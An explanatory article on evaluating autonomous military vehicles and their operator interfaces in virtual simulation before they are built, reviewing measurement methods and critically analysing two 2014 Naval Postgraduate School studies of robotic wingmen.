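# Testing Autonomous Systems and Their Human Interfaces in Virtual Simulation Before They Are Built

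## How a system that does not exist can be tested with people

Before engineers build an autonomous vehicle, aircraft or robot, they can test a simulated version with the people who would direct it. The participants sit at simulated equipment, give the machine tasks, read its messages and make decisions, while researchers record what they ask for, what they miss and what they choose. Much of this work is military, because armed forces plan equipment many years before they receive it.

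Such a study usually tests the human-autonomy interface, meaning the displays, controls, messages and alerts that a person uses to task an autonomous system and learn what it is doing. Designers have to decide early what this interface will carry. Suppose a platoon leader will want to know why a robotic vehicle left its post. The vehicle's software then has to log its reasons in a form that a person can read, the radio link needs the capacity to carry them, and the leader's tablet needs room to show them. Adding this to a specification takes a few lines, but adding it to a finished vehicle may require new software, a new radio and another round of testing. At the specification stage, however, designers have no vehicle with which to find out what leaders need, and asking leaders is of limited help because they have never led such a machine and would have to guess.

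The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, they check that the design will let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". At the second, they check that the interface, training and tactics have been shown to achieve this. While the weapon is still a design, its developers therefore have to argue that people will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, and simulation with real people is one of the few ways to gather evidence that early.

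### Levels of autonomy

A leader might want an unmanned vehicle to watch a road. With remote operation, a soldier at a distance steers the vehicle to a hilltop, turns its camera and studies the video. The soldier needs a steady picture with little delay, a steering control and a warning when the radio signal weakens, and can do little else during the task. With supervised autonomy, the vehicle drives itself and scans the road while a person watches over it and can step in. The supervisor seldom needs a joystick but does need alerts that show what the vehicle is about to do early enough to stop it.

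A fully autonomous vehicle takes the order as a task and works out where to stand, when to move and what to report. Its leader needs a way to specify which road, for how long, what is worth reporting and what is off limits. Later, the leader needs to know what the vehicle detected, how certain the identification is and why the vehicle moved. A remote driver needs continuous video, but it may only distract a leader who also has thirty soldiers to look after.

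The Department of Defense classifies systems by who selects the target. A remotely operated platform has an operator who is not on board but actively controls it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets with no further intervention. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, since a person can stop an engagement but the weapon does not wait for that person's input. These definitions cover only weapons, so they exclude the unarmed vehicle on the hilltop. Autonomy in these definitions belongs to a function rather than a whole machine, so a vehicle might drive itself across country and still fire only at targets a soldier has selected.

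Nor does engineering alone fix the level. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the case of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, markets as having an operator who supervises. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator nevertheless makes the final call on each engagement. An interface team that knew only what the drone could do would have designed for the wrong job. (The same article reports that the White House has ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so later wording may differ from the 2023 text.)

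### Virtual, constructive and live

Military analysts classify simulations and tests by whether the people and equipment in them are real. In a virtual simulation, such as a flight simulator, real people operate simulated equipment in a simulated world. In a constructive simulation, simulated people operate simulated equipment, and no human takes part during the run. In a live test, real people operate real equipment.

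Constructive simulation is fast enough for planners to run the same battle thousands of times, varying the number of vehicles, the range of their sensors or the weather. But the simulated leader follows rules that a programmer wrote, so planners cannot learn from these runs that real leaders misread a certain alert or ignore it when they are busy. Live tests include real leaders, along with dust, fatigue and bad radio links, but they need the machine. Virtual simulation puts a real person in charge before the machine exists, so it suits early questions about interfaces. Researchers often mix the types. For example, a participant at a console may lead simulated vehicles against a computer-controlled enemy force.

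### Standing in for the missing machine

Something still has to produce the behaviour of the autonomous system, and researchers have three usual ways of supplying it.

With scripted autonomy, the experimenter writes the machine's behaviour in advance. For example, the vehicle reaches the hilltop at minute six, reports a truck at minute nine and shifts position at minute eleven. Every participant meets the same events, which makes their decisions easy to compare. The method assumes that the experimenter has correctly guessed how a future machine will act and fail, but scripted failures tend to be limited to those the experimenter thought of. It also assumes that participants will stay within the script. If a leader orders the vehicle to hide behind a barn and nobody planned for that order, the vehicle will not respond sensibly.

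The Wizard-of-Oz method avoids that rigidity. A hidden person, the wizard, plays the part of the autonomous system while the participant believes it is a machine. The wizard can understand a spoken order, drive the vehicle behind the barn and send back a message. The method assumes that a person can imitate a machine convincingly and consistently, without giving it human abilities. Riek reviewed 54 Wizard-of-Oz experiments with robots, published from 2001 to 2011, and found that 90.7% restricted what the wizard could make the robot say or do, but only 11% restricted what the wizard could recognise. In most of these experiments, then, the simulated robot may have recognised as much as a person could, even though its speech and actions were limited. Only 3.7% of the experiments, or two out of 54, reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Missing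 reports do not prove that researchers skipped these checks, but they leave readers unable to tell whether participants were responding to a plausible future robot or to human abilities that such a robot would lack.

The remaining way is software-in-the-loop, in which the vehicle's actual control software runs inside a simulated world. Nobody has to guess how the software will choose, but at least a prototype of it must exist, so this method can only be used later in a project. It also assumes that the simulation gives the software the same inputs the real world would. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) explains why the connection must run in both directions. Spacecraft engineers have often tested software by playing it pre-recorded data, which shows that the code runs but not what its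 decisions lead to. In a closed loop, the software issues a command, the simulation works out the new state of the craft, and that state becomes the next input, so the software must handle the consequences of a poor choice. Controllers that do well in simulation can still fail on real hardware because of sensor noise, the limits of motors and thrusters, or physical effects that the model leaves out, a problem engineers call the simulation-to-reality gap. The spacecraft work concerns machines without a leader at a console. When a person is in the loop, they learn to expect any behaviour that exists only in the simulation.

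### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real thing in a stated respect. A simulator can have high fidelity in one respect and low fidelity in another, although people often speak of fidelity as a single quantity. One simulator may show every leaf on the trees but include a robotic vehicle that never gets lost. Another may draw the terrain as coloured squares but reproduce exactly the delays, gaps and mistakes in the vehicle's reports. The second is probably the better choice for studying which reports a leader needs, but it is useless for studying whether a leader can spot a stuck wheel on video.

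Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, sort simulated environments along three dimensions: how much team members depend on one another, how directly the task carries over to the real job, and how sophisticated the artificial teammates are. They consider dependence probably the most important, and it is also the easiest to define. At the lowest level, each member works alone and the team's product is the sum of the parts. At higher levels, work passes down a line from one member to the next, then back and forth between neighbours, and finally among all members at once. A vehicle that watches its road for an hour while the leader attends to other things is near the low end. Dependence is much higher if the leader moves the vehicle in response to its reports and the new position changes what it can report. A simulation without this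 back-and-forth leaves out much of the work of leading the vehicle, however good its graphics are. Asiala and colleagues found no solid way to measure the other two dimensions, so whether a task is "relevant" or an agent "sophisticated" remains a matter of judgement.

Higher fidelity costs more and can be wasteful early on. Hobbs and colleagues begin with textbook-level physics, which is enough to expose a bad algorithm, and add detail, then the flight processor, then physical sensors and actuators. Interface designers can likewise reject a confusing message on a crude mock-up before paying for a detailed one. Fidelity alone does not ensure that the simulation will rank two displays as reality would (relative validity), still less that it will give the same numbers (absolute validity). One reason for caution is a review of 76 studies of teams of humans and autonomous agents, cited in *Advancing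 Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). Most of the studies took place in laboratories and had limited bearing on real settings.

### How a study runs

A study first analyzes the leader's task and designs the screen later. In *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, Zach (2016) did this first stage for a planned US Marine Corps reconnaissance system of air and ground robots that would work with small units. He took the Marines' standard planning sequence, from the first look at a mission to the supervision of troops carrying it out, and broke each stage into the smallest capacities it requires. For each capacity, he then examined what the human and the machine would need from each other. The method, Coactive Design, groups these needs under observability (whether each can see what the other is doing), predictability (whether each can foresee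 what the other will do next) and directability (whether each can influence the other). The analysis covers details such as sensor settings, formations and maintenance alerts.

This work produces a list of candidate information needs. For the vehicle on the hilltop, the list might include position, the stretch of road in view, confidence in each identification, remaining fuel, the next intended move, and the reason for the last one. A leader under pressure cannot read all of these. Analysis alone does not reveal which ones will change a decision, so the list is a set of hypotheses to test in simulation.

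The researchers next write a scenario in which the information matters. If the vehicle only watched an empty road for forty minutes, every display would do equally well. In the scenario, mist hides part of the road, and a truck appears that the vehicle identifies with low confidence, just as the leader gets a radio call about an unrelated problem. They build the stand-in for the autonomy to fit these events and try it out on colleagues.

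The next step is choosing participants, which is usually a compromise. Serving leaders know the job but are scarce and busy. Students are plentiful and can show whether people notice a symbol, but not what a platoon leader would do after noticing it. All participants need practice with the interface first, or the study will measure how unfamiliar they are with it.

The comparison should vary only one feature of the interface. Half the participants might see the vehicle's next intended move while the other half do not. Alternatively, each participant can use both versions, with half starting on each so that practice does not favour either. If researchers change the map, colours and alerts together, they may get a better display, but they will not know why it is better. During the run, they log each order, its timing and the information on screen at the time. They also log every question participants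 ask aloud, because a request for something the display lacks is direct evidence of a need.

Interviews after the session can uncover reasons that a log doesn't record. For example, two leaders may both pull the vehicle back at minute twelve, one because she doubted its report and the other because he believed it. Replaying the moment on screen helps people recall their reasons, though they may still make them sound neater than they were. The team ought to then revise the interface and run the study again, since the main attraction of the Wizard-of-Oz method is that the design is still easy to change. However, only 24.1% of the experiments in Riek's review reported using the method iteratively.

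### Measuring awareness, workload and trust

A leader can choose well by luck, so as well as recording decisions, researchers measure what participants understood, how hard they had to work and how much they trusted the machine.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The leader perceives that the vehicle has halted, understands that it halted because a wall blocks its view, and anticipates that the northern end of the road will go unwatched for ten minutes. The American engineer Mica Endsley developed this three-level account, which remains the basis of most measurement of situation awareness. Some critics regard the term as a mere label for several mental processes, while others place awareness in the whole system of people and tools instead of in one person.

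Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) relies on pausing events, which only a simulation allows. The researcher freezes the simulation and hides the displays, and the participant answers questions about the situation that have right and wrong answers. In *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, researchers froze a flight simulation six times, for no more than five minutes each. Participants turned away from the displays and answered 38 written questions in all, and their score was the number they got right.

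Good questions depend on the task analysis done at the start of the study. For the intensive-care teams in *Do team and task performance improve after training situation awareness?*, experts first identified the main goals of the session, and the questions were based on those goals. Researchers also have to know in advance what will happen. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* notes this about a military exercise in which a questionnaire appeared on each staff member's monitor twice a day. This is easy when a vehicle follows a script, but a vehicle running real software may do something nobody has prepared a question for.

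Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Situation Awareness*, combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 different tools. Most had limited evidence that they measure what they should. SAGAT had the most evidence, and they recommend it as current best practice while acknowledging that it is awkward to use. Participants can instead rate their own awareness afterwards, which is simple, but a leader who never noticed the truck will not know they missed it. Researchers can also question people while they carry on working. This option matters to anyone who hopes to repeat a study on real equipment, because interruptions are a problem in real traffic, as *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* points out, so a score from a frozen simulation may have no direct counterpart in a live test.

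Workload is the demand that a task places on a person relative to what that person can give. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a run the participant rates six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how poorly the task went. In the full version the participant also goes through all 15 possible pairs of these and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. If *r* is the rating of an item and *w* the number of times the participant picked it, the overall score is

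W = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15.

An item that wins all five of its pairings therefore carries a third of the total weight. Many researchers skip the pairings and take the plain average. Either method gives one number for a whole run, which can hide a bad minute in a quiet hour. People also use the scale differently, so comparing one person's scores on two displays is safer than comparing two people's scores.

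Trust is harder to measure. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that another agent will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose something. Both conditions are hard to meet in a simulator, where nobody gets hurt. Experimenters have created stakes by offering performance bonuses or by simulating an attack on a convoy whose route the participant planned with automated advice. However, participants may not treat losing a bonus as they would treat losing a patrol.

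Questionnaires measure trust, which is an attitude, though Kohn and colleagues complain that researchers too often write their own without checking what they measure. Reliance is the matching behaviour, seen in whether the leader acted on the vehicle's report or sent someone to look. Trust and reliance generally rise and fall together, but according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* the strength of the link varies widely. An overloaded leader with no one to send may accept a report from a machine she distrusts, so the advice is to collect both measures.

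Designers want calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable the system is, and a count of accepted reports cannot establish it. Suppose the vehicle sends 100 reports, of which 80 are right. One leader accepts 64 of the right reports and 16 of the wrong ones. Another accepts 76 of the right reports and 4 of the wrong ones. Both have accepted 80 reports from a machine that is right 80% of the time, but the first accepts right and wrong reports at the same rate, while the second can mostly tell them apart. To detect this difference, the experimenter must know which reports were wrong, and in a simulation the experimenter decides that in advance.

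## Do leaders decide differently with an autonomous wingman? A 2014 experiment

The US Army's Bradley, a tracked vehicle that carries infantry and a cannon, normally operates in sections of two whose crews depend on each other. The section leader rides in one vehicle, and the other is the wingman. When the section expects to meet an enemy, one Bradley stops where it can watch the ground ahead while the other drives forward, and then they swap. A leader who drives forward relies on the wingman's crew to spot an enemy, recognise it and fire in time.

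*A comparison of tactical leader decision making between automated and live counterparts* (Patton, 2014) tested whether leaders would decide differently with an autonomous wingman that had nobody aboard. Patton, a US Army major at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, argued that it may be important to know this before anyone develops or uses such machines. If leaders decide as they always have, designers can start from the information that human crews already exchange. If leaders hesitate or keep the machine out of the fight, the interface may have to supply something that a human crew provides unprompted.

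### Five decisions in a simulated mission

Thirty military personnel led a mission in Virtual Battlespace 2, a training simulator that grew out of a commercial video game. They were randomly assigned to lead the mission with either an unmanned ground vehicle as the wingman or a live wingman. The experiment also included a practice scenario.

The mission contained five decision points. Patton scored the path each participant took, two decisions about movement, and two about tactics. He compared the decisions with a standard based on Army doctrine for Bradley sections and the views of subject matter experts. He also measured how long participants took to decide and how confident they were in their decisions.

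Distrust could affect any of these measures. A leader who doubts that the machine will spot an ambush might take a longer route with more cover, or wait before crossing open ground. But leaders also have a reason to be bolder with an empty vehicle, because no crew would die if it were lost. If half the leaders kept the machine further back than they would a human wingman and half sent it further forward, its average position could match a human wingman's even though every leader treated the two differently. Researchers therefore have to compare the spread of the scores as well as their averages.

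Doctrine is also a difficult standard to use because Bradley doctrine assumes that every vehicle has a crew. Sending an empty wingman first around a blind corner may be sensible, but the decision could score poorly under rules written for two crewed vehicles. Equal scores could therefore mean either that leaders handled the autonomous wingman well or that they missed a chance to use it in ways they would never use a crewed one.

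The comparison also depends on how similarly the two wingmen behaved. If both drove, reported and fired alike, the experiment tests only the effect of what participants believed about the wingman. If the live wingman improvised or talked more on the radio, that behaviour could also explain any change in decisions. Human wingmen vary too, so a machine may compare well with a mediocre crew but badly with a good one.

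### What the groups did and said

Patton found no significant difference between the groups in their decisions, the time they took or their confidence. The groups did differ significantly in which aspects of the wingman they trusted most and least. Most participants said they would not trust an autonomous wingman in real combat.

He suggested that leaders would revert to doctrine when the situation is unambiguous and they have some experience with the unmanned system. In an unambiguous situation, most trained leaders may choose the same action whichever wingman they have, so the wingman can make little difference. The result therefore provides little evidence of how a leader would act on a doubtful report from an unfamiliar machine.

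### How much thirty people can reveal

By the usual convention, a gap between the groups is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, assuming the wingman makes no difference. If the gap is not significant, the data are compatible with no difference but also with a range of real differences. That range is wide when there are few participants.

Patton's abstract gives conclusions but not the sizes of the differences behind them, so the number of participants is the best guide to what the experiment could have missed. The calculations below assume that the thirty participants were split into two groups of fifteen.

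Statisticians often express a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If two groups differ by one standard deviation, and their scores follow the usual bell curve, about 84% of one group scores above the other group's average. The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. With *n* people in each group and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

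d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n).

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target. For *n* = 15, the formula gives 1.02 standard deviations. The exact figure is 1.06, because the researcher also has to use the same small sample to estimate how much people vary. The next table shows the chance of detecting smaller differences.

| True difference (standard deviations) | Chance that two groups of 15 detect it | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
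|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 56% | 26 |
| 1.06 | 80% | 15 |

If the autonomous wingman changed decision times by half a standard deviation, an experiment of this size would fail to detect the change about three times out of four.

As a made-up example, suppose leaders with a live wingman take 30 seconds on average to decide, with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and leaders with the autonomous wingman also average exactly 30 seconds. Even with identical averages, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would run from about 7.5 seconds faster to 7.5 seconds slower with the autonomous wingman, and a delay that long could give an enemy gunner time to fire.

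Either-or decisions are even harder to compare. Suppose 12 of 15 leaders with a live wingman choose the doctrinal action at a decision point, but only 6 of 15 do so with the autonomous one. Although the rate halves from 80% to 40%, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a probability of about 6%, so the researcher would report no significant difference. The result would become significant only if the count with the autonomous wingman fell to 5.

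Random assignment stops the experimenter from steering experienced leaders towards one wingman, but small groups can still end up unequal by chance. If 10 of the 30 participants had served in Bradleys, there would be about a one-in-four chance that at least seven of them landed in the same group. Their experience could then hide an effect of the wingman or be mistaken for one. Researchers can prevent this by blocking, which means sorting participants by experience first and then assigning them at random within each category.

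None of this suggests that the autonomous wingman changed decisions. The experiment gives some evidence against a very large effect, at least in a clear situation, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect that could still matter to a designer.

### Testing for sameness

A researcher who wants to show that two wingmen lead to much the same decisions needs a different test. In an equivalence test, the researcher decides beforehand how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the data rule out differences of that size in both directions. For decision time, experienced commanders might say that anything under five seconds is harmless. The researcher can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between five seconds faster and five seconds slower. (The interval is 90% because the method runs two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.)

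In the example above, five seconds is half a standard deviation. Two groups of fifteen could not show equivalence within that margin even if their averages were identical, because the confidence interval would extend about 0.62 standard deviations each way. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about 70 people in each group, and few researchers can get 140 serving leaders into a simulator.

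Having every participant lead both wingmen makes better use of a small sample. A cautious leader is likely to be cautious with either wingman, so comparing each leader with themselves removes much of the variation between individuals. If a person's scores with the two wingmen correlate at 0.5, thirty people could detect a difference of about 0.53 standard deviations with 80% power. With two separate groups of fifteen, the difference would have to be about twice as large. The drawback is that leaders may expect an ambush they have already met, so the researcher needs two missions of similar difficulty and also has to vary the order.

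### Distrust in words and in action

Most of Patton's participants said they would not trust an autonomous wingman in real combat. Yet those who led one in the simulator made much the same decisions as the others, although the experiment was small and could have missed a difference. Several explanations are possible, and they have different consequences for design.

The participants may have had real combat in mind when they answered. Nobody could be hurt in the simulator, so leaders could, without contradicting themselves, rely on the machine there and expect to refuse it in battle. Their answers were also predictions about their own behaviour, and people can be wrong about what they would do in situations they have never faced.

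Leaders may also have decided as their training in doctrine had taught them, which they could do without much trust in the wingman. If so, the gap between what leaders said and what they did should shrink as the situation becomes less clear, because they would then have to decide whether to believe the machine. A simulation could test this by giving every leader the same report and varying how well it fits what they can see for themselves.

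Participants also could not choose their wingman. A commander in the field who distrusts a machine may be able to leave it behind, give it a harmless job or have someone take over its controls. Soldiers working with armed robotic vehicles did something like this in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. They reported low to moderate trust and, consistent with that, chose to do many tasks manually even after substantial training. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that the technology was at an early stage and completely new to the soldiers. A simulation that offers no manual option, or no way to send the machine home, cannot show whether leaders would use one.

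Distrust may also appear between decisions. A leader might follow the usual route but keep checking where the wingman is, or ask it to repeat its reports. Patton's result for decision time is slight evidence against this, since heavy checking ought to slow people down, but the measure could miss checks made on the way to a decision point. A log of every glance at the wingman's status and every request for information would show whether leaders were putting more effort into making the same decisions.

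The groups differed significantly in which aspects of their wingmen they trusted most and least, but this doesn't show that one group trusted its wingmen more overall. Two groups could have equal trust in their wingmen and still rank the parts of a wingman's job differently. In a sample this small, only a large difference would reach significance, so the groups' answers probably differed a lot. But small studies tend to exaggerate the differences that do reach significance, so a repeat of the experiment would probably find a smaller one.

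### From wingman to interface

The answers about trust are probably more useful to an interface designer than the decision scores. If leaders trusted a machine to shoot accurately but doubted that it could tell a farmer from a soldier, the designer would have a reason to show how the machine identified a target and how certain the identification is, and could give less of the screen to the state of the gun. But Patton varied the wingman and not the display, so his experiment cannot show whether extra information would have improved anyone's decisions. Testing that would require comparing displays, with the autonomous wingman in every run.

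A designer also needs to know more than what leaders decide, because the same order can turn out differently depending on who carries it out. *Quantification of Game AI Performance for Junior Leadership Training* reports experiments with more than 40 participants from the Australian Defence Force, who played as members of an infantry section in a game. In one arrangement, humans controlled everyone. In another, a human leader gave orders to computer-controlled soldiers, and in a third, the computer controlled the whole section, including the leader. The three arrangements differed significantly on a set of measures including losses on each side, rounds fired and time to complete the mission. These measures combine the leader's choices with the soldiers' skill in carrying them out, so a section can lose more people under computer control even if its leader gives the same orders they would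 have given to humans. Patton's scores reflect the leader's own judgement more closely, but they don't measure whether the pair of vehicles would have won.

The Army had no autonomous Bradley in 2014, so it could not repeat the mission on real ground. Any machine it eventually built might also be much better or worse than the simulated one, and leaders might then treat it differently. Later work on soldiers' trust has tried to allow for this by varying the equipment. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a table-top wargame in which 13 soldiers worked through two missions, attacking an enemy and seizing a foothold. They had three sets of equipment: a base case, what planners expect to have in 2030, and what they expect in 2040. Simulating a similar range of wingmen, from one that often misidentifies targets to one that rarely does, would show how good the machine has to be before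 leaders start to rely on it, and whether they stop when it gets worse.

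## Officers try out a robotic vehicle in a game

In the same year as Patton's experiment, Kate Murray, a US Marine Corps major and another student at the Naval Postgraduate School, put a robotic vehicle into the same simulator. She wanted to know what officers would say about a machine after playing with it, and whether its developers could use their comments. *Early Synthetic Prototyping* (Murray, 2014) describes the sessions and the Army proposal behind them.

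Early Synthetic Prototyping was a plan to put models of future equipment into an online game, let soldiers fight with them, and pass the results to engineers. The Army Capabilities Integration Center, which worked on the Army's future needs, proposed it as a cheap step before building physical prototypes. Three competing prototypes of the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle had cost more than $177 million and taken 27 months. In a game, developers might consider 10,000 variations of a design instead of ten. They would lose accuracy, but Murray argues that at this stage modeling the exact flight of a shell matters less than learning whether a weapon used in a certain way deserves further study.

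### Three missions with the Robotic Wingman

The officers tried out the Robotic Wingman, a US Army concept for a semi-autonomous armed vehicle (the Army later built a test vehicle called Wingman). Twenty-four officers volunteered. Four took part in a pilot session, and the other twenty took part in five groups of four. Thirteen were Marines, seven were from the Navy, and only three were from the Army, which was developing the concept. Eight of the 24 played no computer games.

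Murray's team prepared three versions of the vehicle. The first had moderate armour, a moderate engine and a machine gun. The second carried a faster-firing minigun, and the third gave up armour for speed. Each player used an ordinary computer with a keyboard and mouse to control a soldier and a vehicle, one at a time. After a practice scenario, the teams had five minutes to plan each mission. The researchers recorded what players said, saved replays, handed out surveys and interviewed each group at the end. They told players that Wingman did not exist and asked them to imagine that its program manager was in the room.

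In the chase mission, four players had to follow an enemy convoy at night until it met a senior officer, then kill the officer. They had to stay hidden until the meeting, but the enemy detected them in 75% of the group runs. Usually a player had misjudged the vehicle's noise or acceleration and followed too closely. Players who stayed too far back lost the convoy, which ended the mission. One successful group sent a vehicle along each side of the road, had another trail the convoy and kept the last as a rear guard. Players also found that they wanted speed while following and armour and firepower for the fight, so a team might need more than one kind of vehicle.

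Players had trouble finding their way at first. Ten reported spatial disorientation in the survey, and all of them mentioned difficulties aloud. They planned on a map seen from above, then switched abruptly to the view from the vehicle. The main picture showed where the turret was pointing, while a small inset showed where the vehicle was heading. A player who lined up the road in the main picture and pressed the forward key might therefore drive off to one side. Players improved with practice, and by the third attempt only two of the 24 could not navigate well enough to carry out their group's plan.

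The attack mission took place in daylight. Two players, each with a vehicle, tried to free prisoners from a camp defended by the other two players and 13 computer-controlled guards. Since a single rocket-propelled grenade could disable a vehicle, the attackers tended to shoot from a distance or circle behind the camp. In the defend mission, two players held a position for five minutes against a much larger force. The game replaced each vehicle they lost, and the wrecks piled up in front of them. Players liked this mission least, partly because the game kept bringing them back to life in places they did not expect.

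Murray suggests that daylight made the attack less disorienting than the chase, but every group played the chase first, so practice could explain the improvement just as well. Murray acknowledges that players may have been tired by the defend mission, which always came last. Varying the mission order between groups would have helped separate these effects.

### What the players asked for

Many requests concerned driving. Players wanted to place waypoints on a map and have the vehicle drive itself from one to the next, avoiding obstacles. They also wanted an autonomous mode that would let the soldier and the vehicle act at the same time. They asked for a small on-screen map showing where they and their teammates were and which way the turret faced. They wanted to save settings, such as lights off and night vision on, and call them up with one button instead of working through menus. Most preferred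 a game controller to the keyboard. They also asked to see the vehicle's status, including damage, fuel and ammunition.

Some players thought that each vehicle needed two operators, one to drive and one to handle the gun. One group thought it essential to have the operators on site, three wanted them elsewhere, and two gave no direct opinion. A player in one of those two groups proposed pairing a crewed vehicle with a robotic one controlled by someone inside the crewed one. Soldiers used a similar arrangement in the field in 2020, according to Janes' *US Army soldiers wrap up first Robotic Combat Vehicle experiment*, although Army planners could easily have thought of it without the game.

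Players also invented jobs for the machine. It could wait in ambush indefinitely, smash through walls, carry supplies, or drive explosives into an enemy position. On patrol around a base, it could draw fire and reveal where the enemy was. More than half the players suggested using it as a decoy. These ideas require different designs, because a decoy should be cheap enough to lose, while several players wanted a vehicle that could survive a rocket. When the interviewer asked one group to choose between many light vehicles and a few tough ones, its members disagreed, so a designer would still have to decide which job mattered most.

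The clearest benefit of play came during the last group's attack mission, from a defender on the opposing side. He fired at a robotic vehicle several times, saw that it did not react, and concluded that its operator did not know anyone was shooting. In the interview, players discussed giving the operator sound from the vehicle or a warning of near misses. Because two people had acted out the problem, the shooter could describe what the operator had missed, though people discussing the concept around a table might have thought of this too.

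### The autonomy that players never had

Players steered the game's robotic vehicles and aimed and fired their guns, which would be called remote operation with real machines. Wingman was meant to be partly autonomous, however, and the vehicles were called "autonomous platform demonstrators" in the game.

One player said there was no automation to allow for a real "wingman". He had wanted to send the robot to a firing position and have it cover him while he went to the prison gate. A player in the next group said the robot was an extension of himself rather than a wingman, because he could not move and control it at the same time. The only independent behaviour described in the interview summaries seems to have been an accident in the pilot session, when the game's artificial intelligence took over a vehicle and launched a frontal attack that nobody had ordered.

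The study therefore gives good evidence that steering the vehicle took up too much of the players' attention, and that they wanted the vehicle to do more of the steering itself. It cannot show that they would have been satisfied if it had. A player using waypoints would no longer have worried about the bushes, but would have wondered why the vehicle had stopped halfway, whether it was stuck or hiding, and whether it would still arrive in time to cover the gate.

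This also limits what a designer can conclude from the list of requests. Murray reports many requests about position, damage and controls, but none for explanations of what the vehicle did. Players steered the vehicle themselves, so they had no need to ask why it had turned left. A designer who relied on this list alone might leave out explanations, because players in the study were never in a situation where they would need them.

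Not all the players wanted more autonomy. Several in the first group were hesitant about an autonomous vehicle, and people in the pilot session worried about hackers and lost communications. They said they would trust the machine more with a human controller nearby. One officer in another group was terrified of robots with guns. A player can have these fears and still want waypoints, so interviewers need to ask about driving and shooting separately.

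A small change could have tested the idea. Murray already had a second room for the opposing team. While the player moved on foot, a colleague in another room could have driven the vehicle on the player's orders, as in a Wizard-of-Oz study. The researchers would have seen which orders players gave, how often they checked on the vehicle and what they asked when it did something unexpected. At first, the colleague could have handled only the driving and left the gun to the player.

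### Faults of the game and faults of the vehicle

A player in a study like this may struggle because of the game, the proposed interface, or the concept itself. A real vehicle might easily roll over a bush that stops the simulated one, but better graphics would not help an operator who has to do two jobs at once. The table sorts some of the difficulties Murray describes and adds checks researchers could make.

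| What happened | Likely source | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| A vehicle got stuck on a small bush | The game treated the bush as a solid obstacle | Drive a similar vehicle through brush |
| A hidden soldier stood up when the player took control of the vehicle | A fault in the game | Correct it and repeat the mission |
| Players struggled with keyboard commands | The keyboard, which a real system need not use | Repeat the mission with a purpose-built controller |
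| Players lost track of the vehicle's direction | Partly the screen layout, partly the problem of driving with a separate turret | Compare layouts in the same mission |
| Players could not move and operate the vehicle together | Partly a rule of the game, partly the demands of steering | Have software or a hidden person drive |
| An operator did not notice incoming fire | Missing sound or warnings | Give half the players a warning |

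The failures in the chase have several possible explanations. The vehicle may have been too loud for secret work, or the game may have exaggerated its noise, as one player suspected. Players may also have lacked information, since one group wanted to know what optics the enemy had and from how far away he could see them. Or they may have driven too boldly. The 75% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, so an engineer couldn't use it to choose among a quieter engine, a corrected noise model, a display of detection range and no change to the vehicle.

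Boldness causes a similar problem. Murray lists the freedom to use a robot aggressively, without fear of casualties, as one of its advantages. But players also said they were more reckless because nothing was real. One player on the enemy side deliberately drew fire, knowing the game would bring him back. A replay of a vehicle charging the enemy doesn't show whether its operator was bold because nobody was inside or because it was only a game. Researchers could test this by having the same players also lead a crewed vehicle in the game. If they were just as reckless with the crewed one, researchers could learn little about robots from their behaviour.

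Murray acknowledges that the study had no control group that discussed Wingman without playing, so she could not compare ideas from the game with those from an ordinary focus group. The comparison would have needed separate groups, because people who had already discussed the vehicle would bring those ideas into the game. Some of the new uses might have come up without any simulation, since many suggestions took shape only as players talked with their interviewers. The interviewers also asked directly about new missions, and players drew on what they knew of drones and tanks.

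Murray's players sat together and could talk freely, whereas players in the online game that was supposed to follow would need headsets. Officers might have deferred to rank, although she saw junior officers contradict their seniors. The simulator automatically recorded little beyond shots, deaths and wounds. Murray recommends also recording players' routes, their time on and off the road, their choice of view and when they cross set lines on the map. The crossing times would show how eager players were to approach the enemy. The study also left out much of the work of keeping a vehicle running, such as refuelling and repair. Players said the game could not teach them about dust, failed batteries or thrown tracks.

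### From a laboratory to an online crowd

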